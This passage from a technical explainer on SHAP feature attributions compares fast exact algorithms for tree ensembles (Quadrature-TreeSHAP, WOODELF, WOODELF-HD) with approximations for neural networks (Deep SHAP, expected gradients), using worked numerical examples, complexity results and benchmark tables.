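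Yu and colleagues chose Chebyshev points, which are nearly optimal for numerical stability, but Linear TreeSHAP is still unstable. In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) measured errors up to $10^{15}$ times larger than those of their own algorithm, TreeGrad-Shap. Computers usually store numbers with about 16 significant digits, so magnifying a rounding error this much can leave almost none of them correct. Although Linear TreeSHAP is exact in theory, rounding errors may make it useless for deep trees.

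### Shapley values as integrals

Two algorithms from 2026, TreeGrad-Shap and Quadrature-TreeSHAP (Wettenstein and colleagues), calculate the Shapley value as an integral and never convert anything into coefficients.

Suppose each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, with all times equally likely. This puts the features in a random order, as Shapley's formula requires. If feature $i$ arrives at time $p$, then each of the other features is already present with probability $p$, independently of the rest. Let $g_i(p)$ be the expected marginal contribution of $i$ at that time. The Shapley value is its average over all arrival times:

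$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 g_i(p)\,dp$$

To check this against the subset formula, take a particular coalition $S$ of $s$ other features. The probability that exactly these are present at time $p$ is $p^s(1-p)^{d-s-1}$. Integrating gives

$$\int_0^1 p^s(1-p)^{d-s-1}\,dp = \frac{s!\,(d-s-1)!}{d!}$$

which is the weight of $S$ in Shapley's formula. Guillermo Owen published this representation in 1972. At $p=1/2$, all coalitions of the other features are equally likely, so $g_i(1/2)$ is the Banzhaf value. Other values of $p$ give *weighted Banzhaf values*, and the Shapley value is the average of all of them.

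For most models, calculating $g_i(p)$ would still require every coalition. For a leaf of a tree it doesn't, because the leaf's contribution is a product with one factor per feature. The features are present independently of one another, so the expected product is the product of the expected factors. For a leaf that holds the number $a$, this gives

$$\phi_i = a\,(t_i-r_i)\int_0^1 \prod_{j\neq i}\bigl[(1-p)\,r_j+p\,t_j\bigr]\,dp$$

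where the product covers the other features on the path. In the fever and cough tree, both $r_j$ are 1/2 and both $t_j$ are 1, so A's Shapley value is

$$\phi_A = 80\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^1\Bigl[\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)+p\Bigr]dp = 20\int_0^1(1+p)\,dp = 30$$

The expected contribution rises from 20 at $p=0$, where A joins first, to 40 at $p=1$, where A joins last.

A *quadrature rule* replaces an integral with a weighted sum of the function's values at a few points. The Gauss–Legendre rule with $q$ points gives the exact integral of any polynomial of degree up to $2q-1$. In the example, using the single point $p=1/2$ gives $20 \times 1.5 = 30$.

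If a path tests $k$ different features, the product has $k-1$ factors, so $k/2$ points, rounded up, are enough for an exact answer. TreeGrad-Shap uses enough points for the deepest tree. Quadrature-TreeSHAP always uses 8, which is exact for up to 16 different features per path. The tree can be deeper than 16 levels, because repeated tests on a feature count only once.

Both algorithms calculate the products for all the leaves in one pass through the tree. With 8 points, the steps are:

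1. On the way down, keep 8 running products, one for each point, and multiply them by the new feature's factor at each branch.
2. At a leaf, multiply the products by the leaf's value.
3. On the way back up, add the 8 numbers from the left branch to those from the right.
4. At each branch, divide out the factor of the feature it tests, take the weighted sum over the 8 points, and add the result to that feature's attribution.

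If the path has already tested the same feature, the last step also subtracts what the earlier test contributed for these leaves. Each node takes a fixed amount of work, so the running time with 8 points is on the order of $MTL$ and no longer depends on the depth.

To derive TreeGrad-Shap, Li and colleagues gave each feature its own probability of being present and differentiated the game's expected value with respect to those probabilities. Wettenstein and colleagues say their algorithm is algebraically equivalent to TreeGrad-Shap for single features, but their derivation also covers interactions among any number of features.

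In a comparison of Python versions, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was 2.2 to 2.7 times faster than TreeGrad-Shap. Most of this speedup must come from the implementation rather than the fixed number of points, because Quadrature-TreeSHAP was 2.5 times faster when TreeGrad-Shap used only 3 points and 2.3 times faster when it used 26.

### Why 8 points are enough in practice

In 10 of the 12 XGBoost models in Wettenstein and colleagues' benchmarks, no path has more than 16 different features, so 8 points give an exact answer apart from rounding. The other two models have paths with up to 18 and 48 different features, and would need 9 and 24 points respectively.

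Eight points would be too few for a path with 48 features if every factor rose from 0 to 1. The product would then be $p^{47}$, and the rule would underestimate its integral by about 2%. A trained tree cannot contain such a path, because each leaf holds at least one training sample. With 70,000 samples, the product of the shares $r_j$ along a path is therefore at least 1/70,000, so their geometric mean over 48 features is at least 0.79.

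Suppose every share is 0.8 and the input passes every test. The integrand is $(0.8+0.2p)^{47}$, a much flatter curve whose integral is about 0.10. With 8 points, the error is below $4\times10^{-9}$. XGBoost returns attributions in single precision, where rounding alone causes relative errors of up to $6\times10^{-8}$, so extra points would make no visible difference. An input that fails many tests is harder, because each failed test makes a factor fall from $r_j$ to 0.

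The measurements agree with this calculation. In the Python comparison, the two algorithms' attributions differed by at most $2\times10^{-11}$ across nine models, including the one with 48 features on a path, for which TreeGrad-Shap used 26 points.

*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) proves an error bound for any game in which a coalition's value is a product of factors. The bound shrinks geometrically as the number of points grows, and is smaller when the factors change less between $p=0$ and $p=1$. The method uses this bound to choose the number of points for a given accuracy before computing anything, instead of relying on a fixed number such as 8.

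QuadraSHAP also applies the integral to models other than trees. Mohammadi and colleagues used it on a GPU to explain a Cox model, which predicts how long patients survive, with 396,065 features and 30 background patients. The exact rule needed 198,033 points and took 311 seconds per patient. According to the error bound, 41 to 53 points were enough to keep the error below $10^{-6}$. With that many points, the calculation took 0.36 seconds, and the results differed from the exact values by at most $1.75\times10^{-7}$. Both timings are for QuadraSHAP, so they show how much time the error bound saves, not how QuadraSHAP compares with other algorithms for trees.

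**Avoiding cancellation.** Tree SHAP removes a feature from its list of totals by subtracting, one entry at a time, the part that belongs to coalitions with that feature. Subtracting two nearly equal numbers cancels their leading digits, so rounding errors make up a larger part of the result. Each entry is computed from the previous one, so these errors carry through the list. Long paths make this worse because the totals in the middle of the list grow very large.

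In the integral, the factor $(1-p)r_j+pt_j$ is positive at every quadrature point, since $r_j$ is positive and the points lie strictly between 0 and 1. Adding a feature means multiplying by this factor and removing it means dividing by it, and neither operation magnifies relative errors much. The quadrature weights are also positive, so the weighted sum for a leaf involves no cancellation.

Wettenstein and colleagues measured this effect on increasingly deep trees trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing. They compared the sum of the attributions with the difference between the prediction and the reference output, which it should equal. Tree SHAP became unstable beyond depth 32. Quadrature-TreeSHAP stayed accurate, and its error was acceptable even with 6 points. A wrong sum shows that some attributions are wrong, though this check misses errors that cancel out.

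### The XGBoost benchmarks

The 12 benchmark models cover four datasets. For each dataset, Wettenstein and colleagues trained a small model of depth 6, a large one of depth 16, and a "sparse" one with up to 512 leaves per tree and no fixed depth. The table gives the seconds needed to explain 1,000 predictions for five of the models:

| Data | Trees | Depth | Tree SHAP, CPU | Quadrature, CPU | GPUTreeSHAP | Quadrature, GPU |
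|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 1,000 | 16 | 7.84 | 1.31 | 1.62 | 0.60 |
| House prices | 1,000 | 16 | 29.03 | 7.68 | 8.39 | 2.71 |
| Forest cover | 8,000 | 16 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Clothing images | 10,000 | 16 | 51.80 | 5.64 | 14.14 | 2.43 |
| Clothing images | 1,000 | 52 | 8.30 | 0.78 | – | 0.37 |

On the CPU, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was faster for all 12 models, by factors of 1.06 to 10.59, with a median of 3.84. The smallest gain was for the small house-price model, which both algorithms explained in about 3 milliseconds. The largest was for the deepest model, as we would expect, since the algorithm's running time per node doesn't grow with depth.

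On the GPU, it was 1.84 to 6.95 times faster than GPUTreeSHAP for the 11 models that GPUTreeSHAP could handle. Because every path uses the same 8 points, all threads have equal work, and the algorithm doesn't need to pack paths into groups. The three largest speedups, all at least sixfold, were for small models that took less than 10 milliseconds with either algorithm, so these gains matter little to users. For the four large models, it was 1.84 to 5.82 times faster.

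The gains were larger for interactions between pairs of features. On the CPU, the new algorithm was 3.8 to 58 times faster than Tree SHAP for the ten models that Tree SHAP finished within ten minutes. On the GPU, GPUTreeSHAP remained faster for 3 of 11 models.

All these results come from the developers, who had also worked on the older methods. Mitchell was lead author on GPUTreeSHAP, and Peng Yu on Linear TreeSHAP. They are unlikely to have run GPUTreeSHAP badly, but nobody independent has confirmed the exact speedup factors.

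### Large background datasets

In the marginal version, Tree SHAP compares each input with each background row, so its running time is on the order of $MnTL$ for $n$ rows. One of Nadel and Wettenstein's test cases has about 3 million predictions and 4.9 million background rows, or nearly 15 trillion pairs. They estimate that the shap library's algorithm would need 8 years. In practice, the library uses only the first 100 rows of a larger background set, so it would finish sooner but compute attributions relative to those 100 rows instead of all 4.9 million.

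Their algorithm, WOODELF, avoids the pairs by writing each leaf as a Boolean formula. For the leaf that adds 12 to a loan and needs the applicant's income and debt but the background person's number of children, the formula is

$$12\,(\text{income} \wedge \text{debt} \wedge \neg\,\text{children})$$

where a feature is true if it is present. The formula's Shapley values, again 2, 2 and −4, depend only on the number of features with and without a "not" sign.

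The formula, in turn, depends only on which of the path's tests the applicant passes and which the background person passes. On a path with six tests, each person has one of 64 patterns of passes and fails. WOODELF proceeds as follows:

1. For each leaf, count how many background rows have each pattern. This reduces 4.9 million rows to 64 counts.
2. For each pair of an input pattern and a background pattern, find the formula and its Shapley values.
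3. Average these values over the background patterns, using the counts as weights. The result is one table per leaf, with an entry for each input pattern and feature.
4. For each prediction, find the input's pattern at every leaf and add up the entries.

If both the input and the row fail the same test, no mixture of the two reaches the leaf. This leaves three useful combinations per test and $3^D$ per path, or 729 for six tests. The total running time is

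$$O(nTL + MTLD + TL3^DD)$$

which contains no product of $M$ and $n$. Doubling the number of background rows adds to the time but doesn't double the work for each prediction.

PLTreeSHAP, which Artjom Zern, Klaus Broelemann and Gjergji Kasneci published in 2023, had already removed this product. But it repeats the part with $3^D$ for every prediction, whereas WOODELF does it once per leaf. Nadel and Wettenstein compared them on XGBoost models with 100 trees of depth 6:

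| Data | Predictions | Background rows | shap library (estimate) | PLTreeSHAP | WOODELF, CPU | WOODELF, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 472,432 | 118,108 | 10 days | 245 s | 12 s | 10 s |
| Network attacks | 2,984,154 | 4,898,431 | 8 years | 44 min | 162 s | 16 s |

WOODELF ran 16 to 20 times faster than PLTreeSHAP on the CPU. This comparison is more informative than the one with the shap library, whose running times were estimated, because WOODELF and PLTreeSHAP both ran on all the data.

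WOODELF can also calculate path-dependent values. It replaces the counts with a product of the sample shares stored at the nodes, as if a background person passed or failed each test on the path independently of the others. The two value functions therefore differ only in the pattern frequencies. WOODELF's speed advantage over earlier methods is smaller for path-dependent values, and GPUTreeSHAP was faster on the card-fraud data.

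**Deeper trees.** The factor $3^D$ is 729 at depth 6 but more than 14 million at depth 15. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) replaces it with $2^D$. The method uses the fact that a leaf that can be reached with or without a feature is the sum of two simpler leaves, one that requires the feature to be present and one that requires it to be absent.

To see how this helps, split the patterns by their first test. Let $f_0$ and $f_1$ hold the frequencies of background rows that fail and pass it. Let the matrix $P$ hold the Shapley values for formulas that require the feature to be present, and $Q$ those for formulas that require it to be absent. The averages for inputs that fail and pass the test are then

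$$s_0 = Qf_1, \qquad s_1 = P(f_0+f_1)+Qf_1$$

WOODELF-HD needs only two products of half the size, $Qf_1$ and $P(f_0+f_1)$, where the sparse method needs three. Repeating the split for every test reduces the multiplication for one feature from $3^D$ to $2^DD$ steps. WOODELF-HD also merges repeated tests on a feature and handles one leaf at a time, which saves memory.

The researchers timed the algorithms on the card-fraud data with LightGBM models of 100 trees, explaining 118,108 predictions with 472,432 background rows:

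| Maximum depth | PLTreeSHAP | WOODELF | WOODELF-HD, CPU | WOODELF-HD, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 186 s | 12 s | 14 s | 18 s |
| 9 | 39 min | 84 s | 47 s | 44 s |
| 12 | 3.8 h | 58 min | 104 s | 99 s |
| 15 | 12.8 h (estimate) | 36 h (estimate) | 285 s | 171 s |
| 18 | out of memory | out of memory | 24 min | 4.6 min |
| 21 | out of memory | out of memory | 3 h | 12 min |

At depth 12, WOODELF-HD was 33 times faster than the best earlier method. The reported speedup at depth 15 is 162 times, but this is less certain because the PLTreeSHAP time was extrapolated from a single tree. WOODELF-HD's running time still grows exponentially with depth, and the shap library was faster for path-dependent values at depth 21 and above.

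### Costs, limits and current libraries

The table compares the order of the running time and memory. The memory column leaves out the data, the results and the patterns that WOODELF stores for each row.

| Algorithm | Value function | Time | Memory | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree SHAP | Path-dependent | $MTLD^2$ | $D^2+d$ | Unstable beyond depth 32 in one test |
| Fast TreeSHAP v2 | Path-dependent | $TL2^DD+MTLD$ | $L2^D$ | Memory, from about depth 16 |
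| Linear TreeSHAP | Path-dependent | $MTLD$ | $D^2+d$ | Large rounding errors |
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP | Path-dependent | $MTL$ | $D+d$ | Not provably exact above 16 features per path |
| Tree SHAP | Marginal | $MnTL$ | $D+d$ | Large background sets |
| WOODELF | Marginal or path-dependent | $nTL+MTLD+TL3^DD$ | $L3^DD$ | More than 50 GB beyond depth 15 |
| WOODELF-HD | Marginal or path-dependent | $nTL+MTLD+TL2^DD^2$ | $2^DD$ | Time and memory beyond depth 21 |

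Most users use whichever algorithm their library contains. XGBoost used the original Tree SHAP up to version 3.2.0. By May 2026, its developers had merged the CPU version of Quadrature-TreeSHAP, which was due to replace the old code in the next release, and were still working on the GPU version. The commands stay the same, so users don't have to change their programs.

The change also affects the shap library, which passes XGBoost models to XGBoost's own code when the user asks for path-dependent values. It does not affect how marginal values are computed. To compute those with a large background set, users can install WOODELF, a separate Python package that now uses WOODELF-HD by default.

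## How does Deep SHAP approximate the values for a neural network?

Deep SHAP works backwards from a neural network's output to the input features, dividing each neuron's change in output among that neuron's inputs. With a single baseline, it takes one run of the network on the input, one on the baseline and one backward pass, regardless of the number of features. But the attributions are only approximate, and complexity theory strongly suggests that no method this fast can be exact for every network.

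A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies an *activation function* to the sum. A common choice is relu, which replaces negative sums with zero, so $\mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Another is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A network consists of layers of neurons, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

### Why networks have no shortcut like the one for trees

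Tree SHAP is fast because a leaf's contribution is a product with one factor per feature, so the algorithm can process the features one at a time. A neuron's output isn't such a product. Take the neuron $\mathrm{relu}(2x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1):

| Features present | Sum before relu | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

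Feature $x_1$ adds 1 if it joins first and 2 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 1.5. Feature $x_2$ adds 0 or 1, so its value is 0.5. In a neuron with hundreds of inputs, the amount one input adds depends on the total of the others, which can differ for every coalition.

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the features are independent, computing Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output over random inputs, meaning that a fast algorithm for either problem gives a fast algorithm for the other. The attributions add up to the prediction minus the average output, so the average is easy to compute from them.

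The other direction is to include each feature with probability $p$, as in the integral formula of the previous section. The expected output is then a polynomial in $p$, so its values at a limited number of points determine it. Calculating this polynomial with feature $i$ present and again with it absent gives the totals for each coalition size, which are the only totals that Shapley's formula uses.

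The average output is easy to calculate for a linear model or a sum of trees. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that calculating it is #P-hard for a single sigmoid neuron with inputs of 0 or 1. This makes it at least as hard as problems such as counting the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. Nobody knows a fast way to count these splits for long lists of large numbers.

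*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that computing Shapley values remains hard for sigmoid networks even with a single baseline, which removes the average over random inputs. The proof uses weighted voting. Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a motion needs 51 to pass. A can pass it with either B or C, but B and C can't pass it without A. B and C therefore have equal influence, and the Shapley values are 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. A player's value is zero exactly when their votes can never change the result, and no known algorithm can always determine this quickly in larger votes.

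A steep sigmoid neuron comes close to reproducing such a vote. Two relu neurons reproduce it exactly:

$$y = \mathrm{relu}(t - 50) - \mathrm{relu}(t - 51), \qquad t = 50x_A + 49x_B + x_C$$

A fast exact algorithm for all ReLU networks would therefore also solve the voting problem. The difficulty in this example comes from large weights. If all the weights are small whole numbers, we can compute the values quickly by counting the coalitions of each size and total weight.

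The two papers give the following results for the most common models, where "fast" means that the time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model and the data:

| Model | Single baseline | Marginal, background rows | Conditional, observed rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Single tree, or trees whose outputs are added | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Trees that vote for a class | Hard | Hard | Hard |
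| Networks with sigmoid neurons | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The values in the last column are hard to compute because of the data, even when the model is simple. Suppose a model returns the applicant's income. With the conditional value function, other features also get credit for being informative about income, and there are exponentially many combinations of them to condition on. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-hard even for such a model. So no fast algorithm for trees, including path-dependent Tree SHAP, can always return the conditional values unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

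Only some ways of simplifying a network make exact Shapley values practical to compute. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, studied *binarized* networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1. Computing exact values for these networks is hard even with one hidden layer, but it takes polynomial time if the width $W$, the number of neurons per layer, is fixed. The running time is then proportional to $R^W$, where $R$ is the largest number of matching inputs that any neuron needs to output +1. With $R = 3$, this factor is 59,049 for a width of 10 and about $7 \times 10^{23}$ for a width of 50. Depth affects the running time much less, so a narrow network can have many layers and still allow exact values.

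### What hardness does not rule out

These results describe the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) takes advantage of this to compute exact values without evaluating every coalition. Its algorithm groups coalitions and calculates a lower and an upper bound on a feature's marginal contribution within each group. If the two bounds differ, it splits the group according to whether another feature is present.

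In the example neuron, $x_1$ adds between 1 and 2 whatever the value of $x_2$, so its Shapley value lies in this range. If we split the coalitions by whether $x_2$ is present, $x_1$ contributes exactly 1 in one group and exactly 2 in the other. Each group has half the weight, so the Shapley value is 1.5. With more features, the algorithm saves time whenever the lower and upper bounds for a large group are equal, because it can then skip the individual coalitions.

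On a network that recognises handwritten digits, the algorithm found the exact values for an 8 × 8 grid of image patches in 34 seconds, although 64 patches have more than $10^{19}$ coalitions. It succeeded because the network's output was constant across many coalitions when the baseline was zero. Tabular data with 100 background rows were harder, and the largest network it solved exactly had 25 features and took 316 seconds. For one network with 60 features, the algorithm bounded every value to within 10% of the output in 13 seconds, but it failed to find tight bounds for three networks with fewer features. The number of features alone therefore doesn't predict whether exact values can be computed.

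Another approach is to convert the network into a logical circuit. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, give a polynomial-time algorithm for computing SHAP scores on circuits in which at most one branch of any "or" can be true and the branches of any "and" use different features. Decision trees are a special case. Leopoldo Bertossi and Jorge León later compiled binary neural networks into such circuits and used the algorithm to explain them. But the running time depends on the size of the circuit, which can be much larger than the network.

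Sampling can give useful estimates even when exact values are hard to compute, but this hardness limits what an estimate can guarantee. Arenas and colleagues consider formulas that are true when every condition in at least one of several groups holds. They prove, under standard assumptions, that no fast randomised algorithm can always estimate the Shapley values of such a formula with a small relative error, or always determine which of two features has the larger value.

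The result also holds for relu networks. With inputs of 0 or 1, $\mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". If $c$ is the number of groups whose conditions all hold, $1 - \mathrm{relu}(1 - c)$ computes "or". A network with two hidden layers can therefore represent any of these formulas.

This doesn't contradict the sampling bounds for Kernel SHAP, which concern absolute error. If a model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, a moderate number of coalitions is enough to estimate each value to within, say, 0.05. But a feature's true value may be 0.000001, and an estimate that can be off by 0.05 is almost useless for judging its relative size or rank.

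### Components with exact answers

Deep SHAP approximates the Shapley values for a whole network, which are hard to compute, by combining the values for its simpler parts. Lundberg and Lee list three kinds of parts whose values are easy to compute: linear functions, maximums and activation functions with a single input.

**Linear SHAP.** In a linear model $f(x) = w_0 + \sum_j w_j x_j$ with independent features, each feature gets $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, as the first section showed. The base value is

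$$ \phi_0 = w_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j\,\mathbb{E}[x_j]$$

The 2017 paper gives the base value as the constant $w_0$ alone, which violates local accuracy unless the weights times the average feature values sum to zero. Suppose a bank lends 10,000 plus half the applicant's income, minus a fifth of their debt. The average applicant has an income of 40,000 and a debt of 10,000, so the base value is 10,000 + 20,000 − 2,000 = 28,000. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a debt of 5,000 gets 5,000 more for their higher income and 1,000 more for their lower debt. Adding these to 28,000 gives 34,000, the model's actual output, while adding them to $w_0$ = 10,000 gives only 16,000.

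**Max SHAP.** Image networks often use *max pooling*, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. In the three men's quiz game, giving all the credit to the largest score would award A the full 5 dollars instead of 3. Lundberg and Lee's method sorts the inputs and calculates how likely each is to raise the maximum above each of the others when they join in random order. This takes on the order of $d^2$ steps instead of $d2^d$.

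We can get the same running time by dividing the range of values into levels, just as we split the first 4 dollars of the prize between A and B and gave the fifth to A. If the baseline values differ from one another, an input may also reach some levels only when it is absent. The game at each level then has the same form as a leaf in the marginal version of Tree SHAP, and the same fractions give the shares. There are at most $2d$ levels with up to $d$ shares each, so the total number of shares is on the order of $d^2$.

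**Activation functions.** With only one input, the whole change in output belongs to that input.

### From one layer to the next

DeepLIFT, which Deep SHAP builds on, expresses each contribution as a *multiplier*, the contribution of an input divided by the input's difference from its baseline value. If $\phi_i(h)$ is the share of input $i$ in the change of neuron $h$, and $b_i$ is the input's baseline value, then

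$$m_{i \to h} = \frac{\phi_i(h)}{x_i - b_i}$$

A multiplier resembles a slope, except that it describes the whole change from the baseline to the input instead of a very small change near the input. For a linear step, it is simply the weight. For an activation function $g$ whose input changes from $z_0$ to $z$, it is $(g(z) - g(z_0))/(z - z_0)$, which DeepLIFT calls the *Rescale rule*. (If $z$ and $z_0$ are equal, software uses the ordinary derivative.)

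Deep SHAP then combines the multipliers as in the chain rule of calculus. To get from feature $i$ to the output $y$, it multiplies along each path through the network and adds up the paths:

$$m_{i \to y} = \sum_h m_{i \to h}\,m_{h \to y}, \qquad \phi_i \approx m_{i \to y}\,(x_i - b_i)$$

Suppose the output is $3h_1 + 2h_2$, where $h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(2x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is the neuron from before and $h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2)$. The baseline is again (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1).

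1. Run the network on both. The sum in $h_1$ rises from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2. In $h_2$, the sum and the output both rise from 0 to 2.
2. Start from the output. The multipliers of $h_1$ and $h_2$ are their weights, 3 and 2.
3. Go back through the activation functions. The multiplier is 2/3 for $h_1$ and 1 for $h_2$.
4. Go back through the weighted sums. The multiplier of $x_1$ is $3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 2 + 2 \times 1 \times 1 = 6$, and that of $x_2$ is $3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + 2 \times 1 \times 1 = 4$.

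Both features differ from the baseline by 1, so the attributions are 6 and 4. They add up to 10, the full change in the output. The exact Shapley values are 6.5 and 3.5.

### Where the rule goes wrong

The error comes entirely from $h_1$, where the Rescale rule gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ attributions of 4/3 and 2/3 instead of 1.5 and 0.5. Each step is exact on its own. The weighted sum rises by 3, of which $x_1$ contributes 2 and $x_2$ contributes 1, and the relu has only one input, which receives all of the change in its output. The error arises when the rule combines these steps, because it treats every unit of increase in the sum as adding the same 2/3 to the relu's output.

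The first unit of increase in the sum, from −1 to 0, adds nothing to the output, and each later unit adds 1. The unit from $x_2$ therefore adds nothing if $x_2$ joins first and 1 if it joins second. The Shapley value averages over these cases, whereas the Rescale rule does not depend on the order. The rule is exact for a neuron if the sum stays on the same side of zero for every coalition, since the relu is then linear over the whole range.

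The error can also violate symmetry. Changing the constant from −1 to −2 gives $\mathrm{relu}(2x_1 + x_2 - 2)$, which is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. The features are interchangeable in this game, so each should get 1/2. The Rescale rule gives them 2/3 and 1/3, in proportion to their weights.

In the voting network, where the weights are far apart, the rule does much worse. The total $t$ rises from 0 to 100 and the output from 0 to 1, so the rule attributes 0.01 to each vote. A, B and C get 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, although B and C have the same influence. C's exact value of 1/6 is almost 17 times as large as its attribution. Neurons with sharp thresholds and unequal weights create the same problem on a smaller scale, though a trained network is unlikely to look exactly like this one.

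A newer version of DeepLIFT by Avanti Shrikumar, Peyton Greenside and Anshul Kundaje corrects some of these errors with a rule called RevealCancel. It separates the inputs that raise a neuron's sum from those that lower it, treats each group as one player, and averages each player's effect over the two orders in which they can join. For $\mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$ with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (2, 1), the Rescale rule gives 2 and −1, while RevealCancel gives the exact values, 1.5 and −0.5. But RevealCancel still divides the credit within each group in proportion to the inputs' contributions to the sum, so it doesn't change the result for $h_1$ or the vote, where every input raises the sum.

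### Layers without a simple rule

A transformer, the type of network used in most language models, also multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. An attention layer, for example, multiplies attention weights by numbers calculated from the words. A product $ab$ has only two players, so its exact Shapley values are easy to find. If $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the baseline values, the share of $a$ is

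$$\phi_a = (a - a_0)\,\frac{b + b_0}{2}$$

If an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the number it multiplies rises from 5 to 10, the product rises from 1 to 6. The attention weight accounts for 3 of this change, which is its increase of 0.4 times the other number's average of 7.5, and the other number accounts for the remaining 2. But attention weights come from the softmax function, which divides by a sum over many words, so a rule for functions with one input doesn't cover this step.

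When the shap library's code for PyTorch neural networks reaches a layer for which it has no rule, it prints a warning and uses the ordinary gradient for that layer. The gradient describes only the effect of very small changes near the input, so the attributions may no longer add up to the right total.

By default, the library therefore checks whether the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output for the background data, and raises an error if they don't. Turning this check off removes the error message without correcting the attributions. Attributions can also pass the check and still be inaccurate, like the 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 in the voting example, which have exactly the right sum.

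### Many baselines and several models

Lundberg and Lee used the average input as Deep SHAP's baseline. This matches the marginal value function only if the network is linear. Suppose the background data consist of the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), and we want to explain $h_1$ for the input (1, 1). The neuron returns 0 and 2 for the two rows, or 1 on average, so the attributions should add up to 2 − 1 = 1. But the neuron returns 0.5 for the average row, (0.5, 0.5), so Deep SHAP gives attributions of 1 and 0.5, which add up to 1.5.

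Hugh Chen, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee instead apply the Rescale rule to each background row separately and average the attributions. In the example, the rows give (4/3, 2/3) and (0, 0), so the averages are 2/3 and 1/3. These add up to the correct total, but the exact Shapley values are 0.75 and 0.25. Averaging over rows removes the error from using a single average baseline, but not the error from the rule itself.

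With 100 background rows, Deep SHAP takes about 100 forward and 100 backward passes, compared with over 210,000 model calls for Kernel SHAP with 30 features and the default budget.

In 2022, Chen, Lundberg and Lee extended the method to a series of models of different kinds, where one model's output is another's input. Suppose a bank's model uses a credit score from another company's model. An applicant's score is 30 points above the baseline, with 50 points attributed to income and −20 to debt, and the method attributes 600 dollars of the loan to the score. Each point is worth 20 dollars, so income gets 1,000 dollars and debt gets −400. The bank can calculate these amounts without seeing the other company's model, as long as it receives the attributions for the score.

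The method assumes that each point of the score changes the final output by the same amount, whichever feature it comes from. This assumption can be badly wrong when large effects nearly cancel. Suppose the score is 1 point above the baseline because income adds 50 and debt subtracts 49, and that point qualifies the applicant for an extra 600 dollars. The method then attributes 30,000 dollars to income and −29,400 dollars to debt. The same can happen inside a network, where positive and negative inputs to a neuron often cancel.

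### Expected gradients

The shap library's GradientExplainer uses *expected gradients*, which Gabriel Erion and colleagues proposed in 2019. It picks a background row $b$ at random and a random point on the straight line from $b$ to the input. It then multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the input and the row. Averaging over many such draws estimates

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{b,\alpha}\!\left[(x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + \alpha(x - b)\bigr)\right]$$

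where $\alpha$ is uniform between 0 and 1. With a single baseline, this is a well-known method called Integrated Gradients. It requires no special rule for each type of layer, only a model with gradients, so it also works for transformers.

From (0, 0) to (1, 1), the sum in $h_1$ is $3\alpha - 1$, which is positive for two thirds of the path. The gradients there are 2 and 1, so the attributions are 4/3 and 2/3, the same as with the Rescale rule. In deeper networks, Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule can differ, but Sarpong and Commey note that the Rescale rule approaches Integrated Gradients when the steps between inputs are small.

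The attributions differ from Shapley values because the features change together along the path instead of being added one at a time. Drawing more points reduces the random error, but the estimates converge to 4/3 and 2/3, not to the Shapley values of 1.5 and 0.5. The random error can also be large. In the voting network, the gradient is zero except on 1% of the path, between 50 and 51 votes. If we draw 100 random points, there is a 37% chance that they all miss this stretch and every attribution is zero.

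### Propagating averages over coalitions

*Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation*, which Marco Ancona, Cengiz Öztireli and Markus Gross published in 2019, follows Shapley's formula more closely than Deep SHAP does. For each feature and each coalition size, it estimates the network's average output over all coalitions of that size, both with and without the feature. It then averages the differences over the sizes to estimate the feature's Shapley value.

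The method tracks distributions instead of running the network on each coalition. If a random half of the inputs are present, a neuron's weighted sum is a random number whose mean and variance we can calculate directly. The method assumes this number is normally distributed, calculates the mean and variance after the activation function, and passes them to the next layer. Covering every feature and coalition size takes on the order of $d^2$ passes, although a user can save time by skipping some sizes.

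The voting network again shows what this assumption costs. The last column of the table uses the exact mean and variance of the total $t$ for each coalition size:

| Player | Exact value | Rescale rule or expected gradients | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

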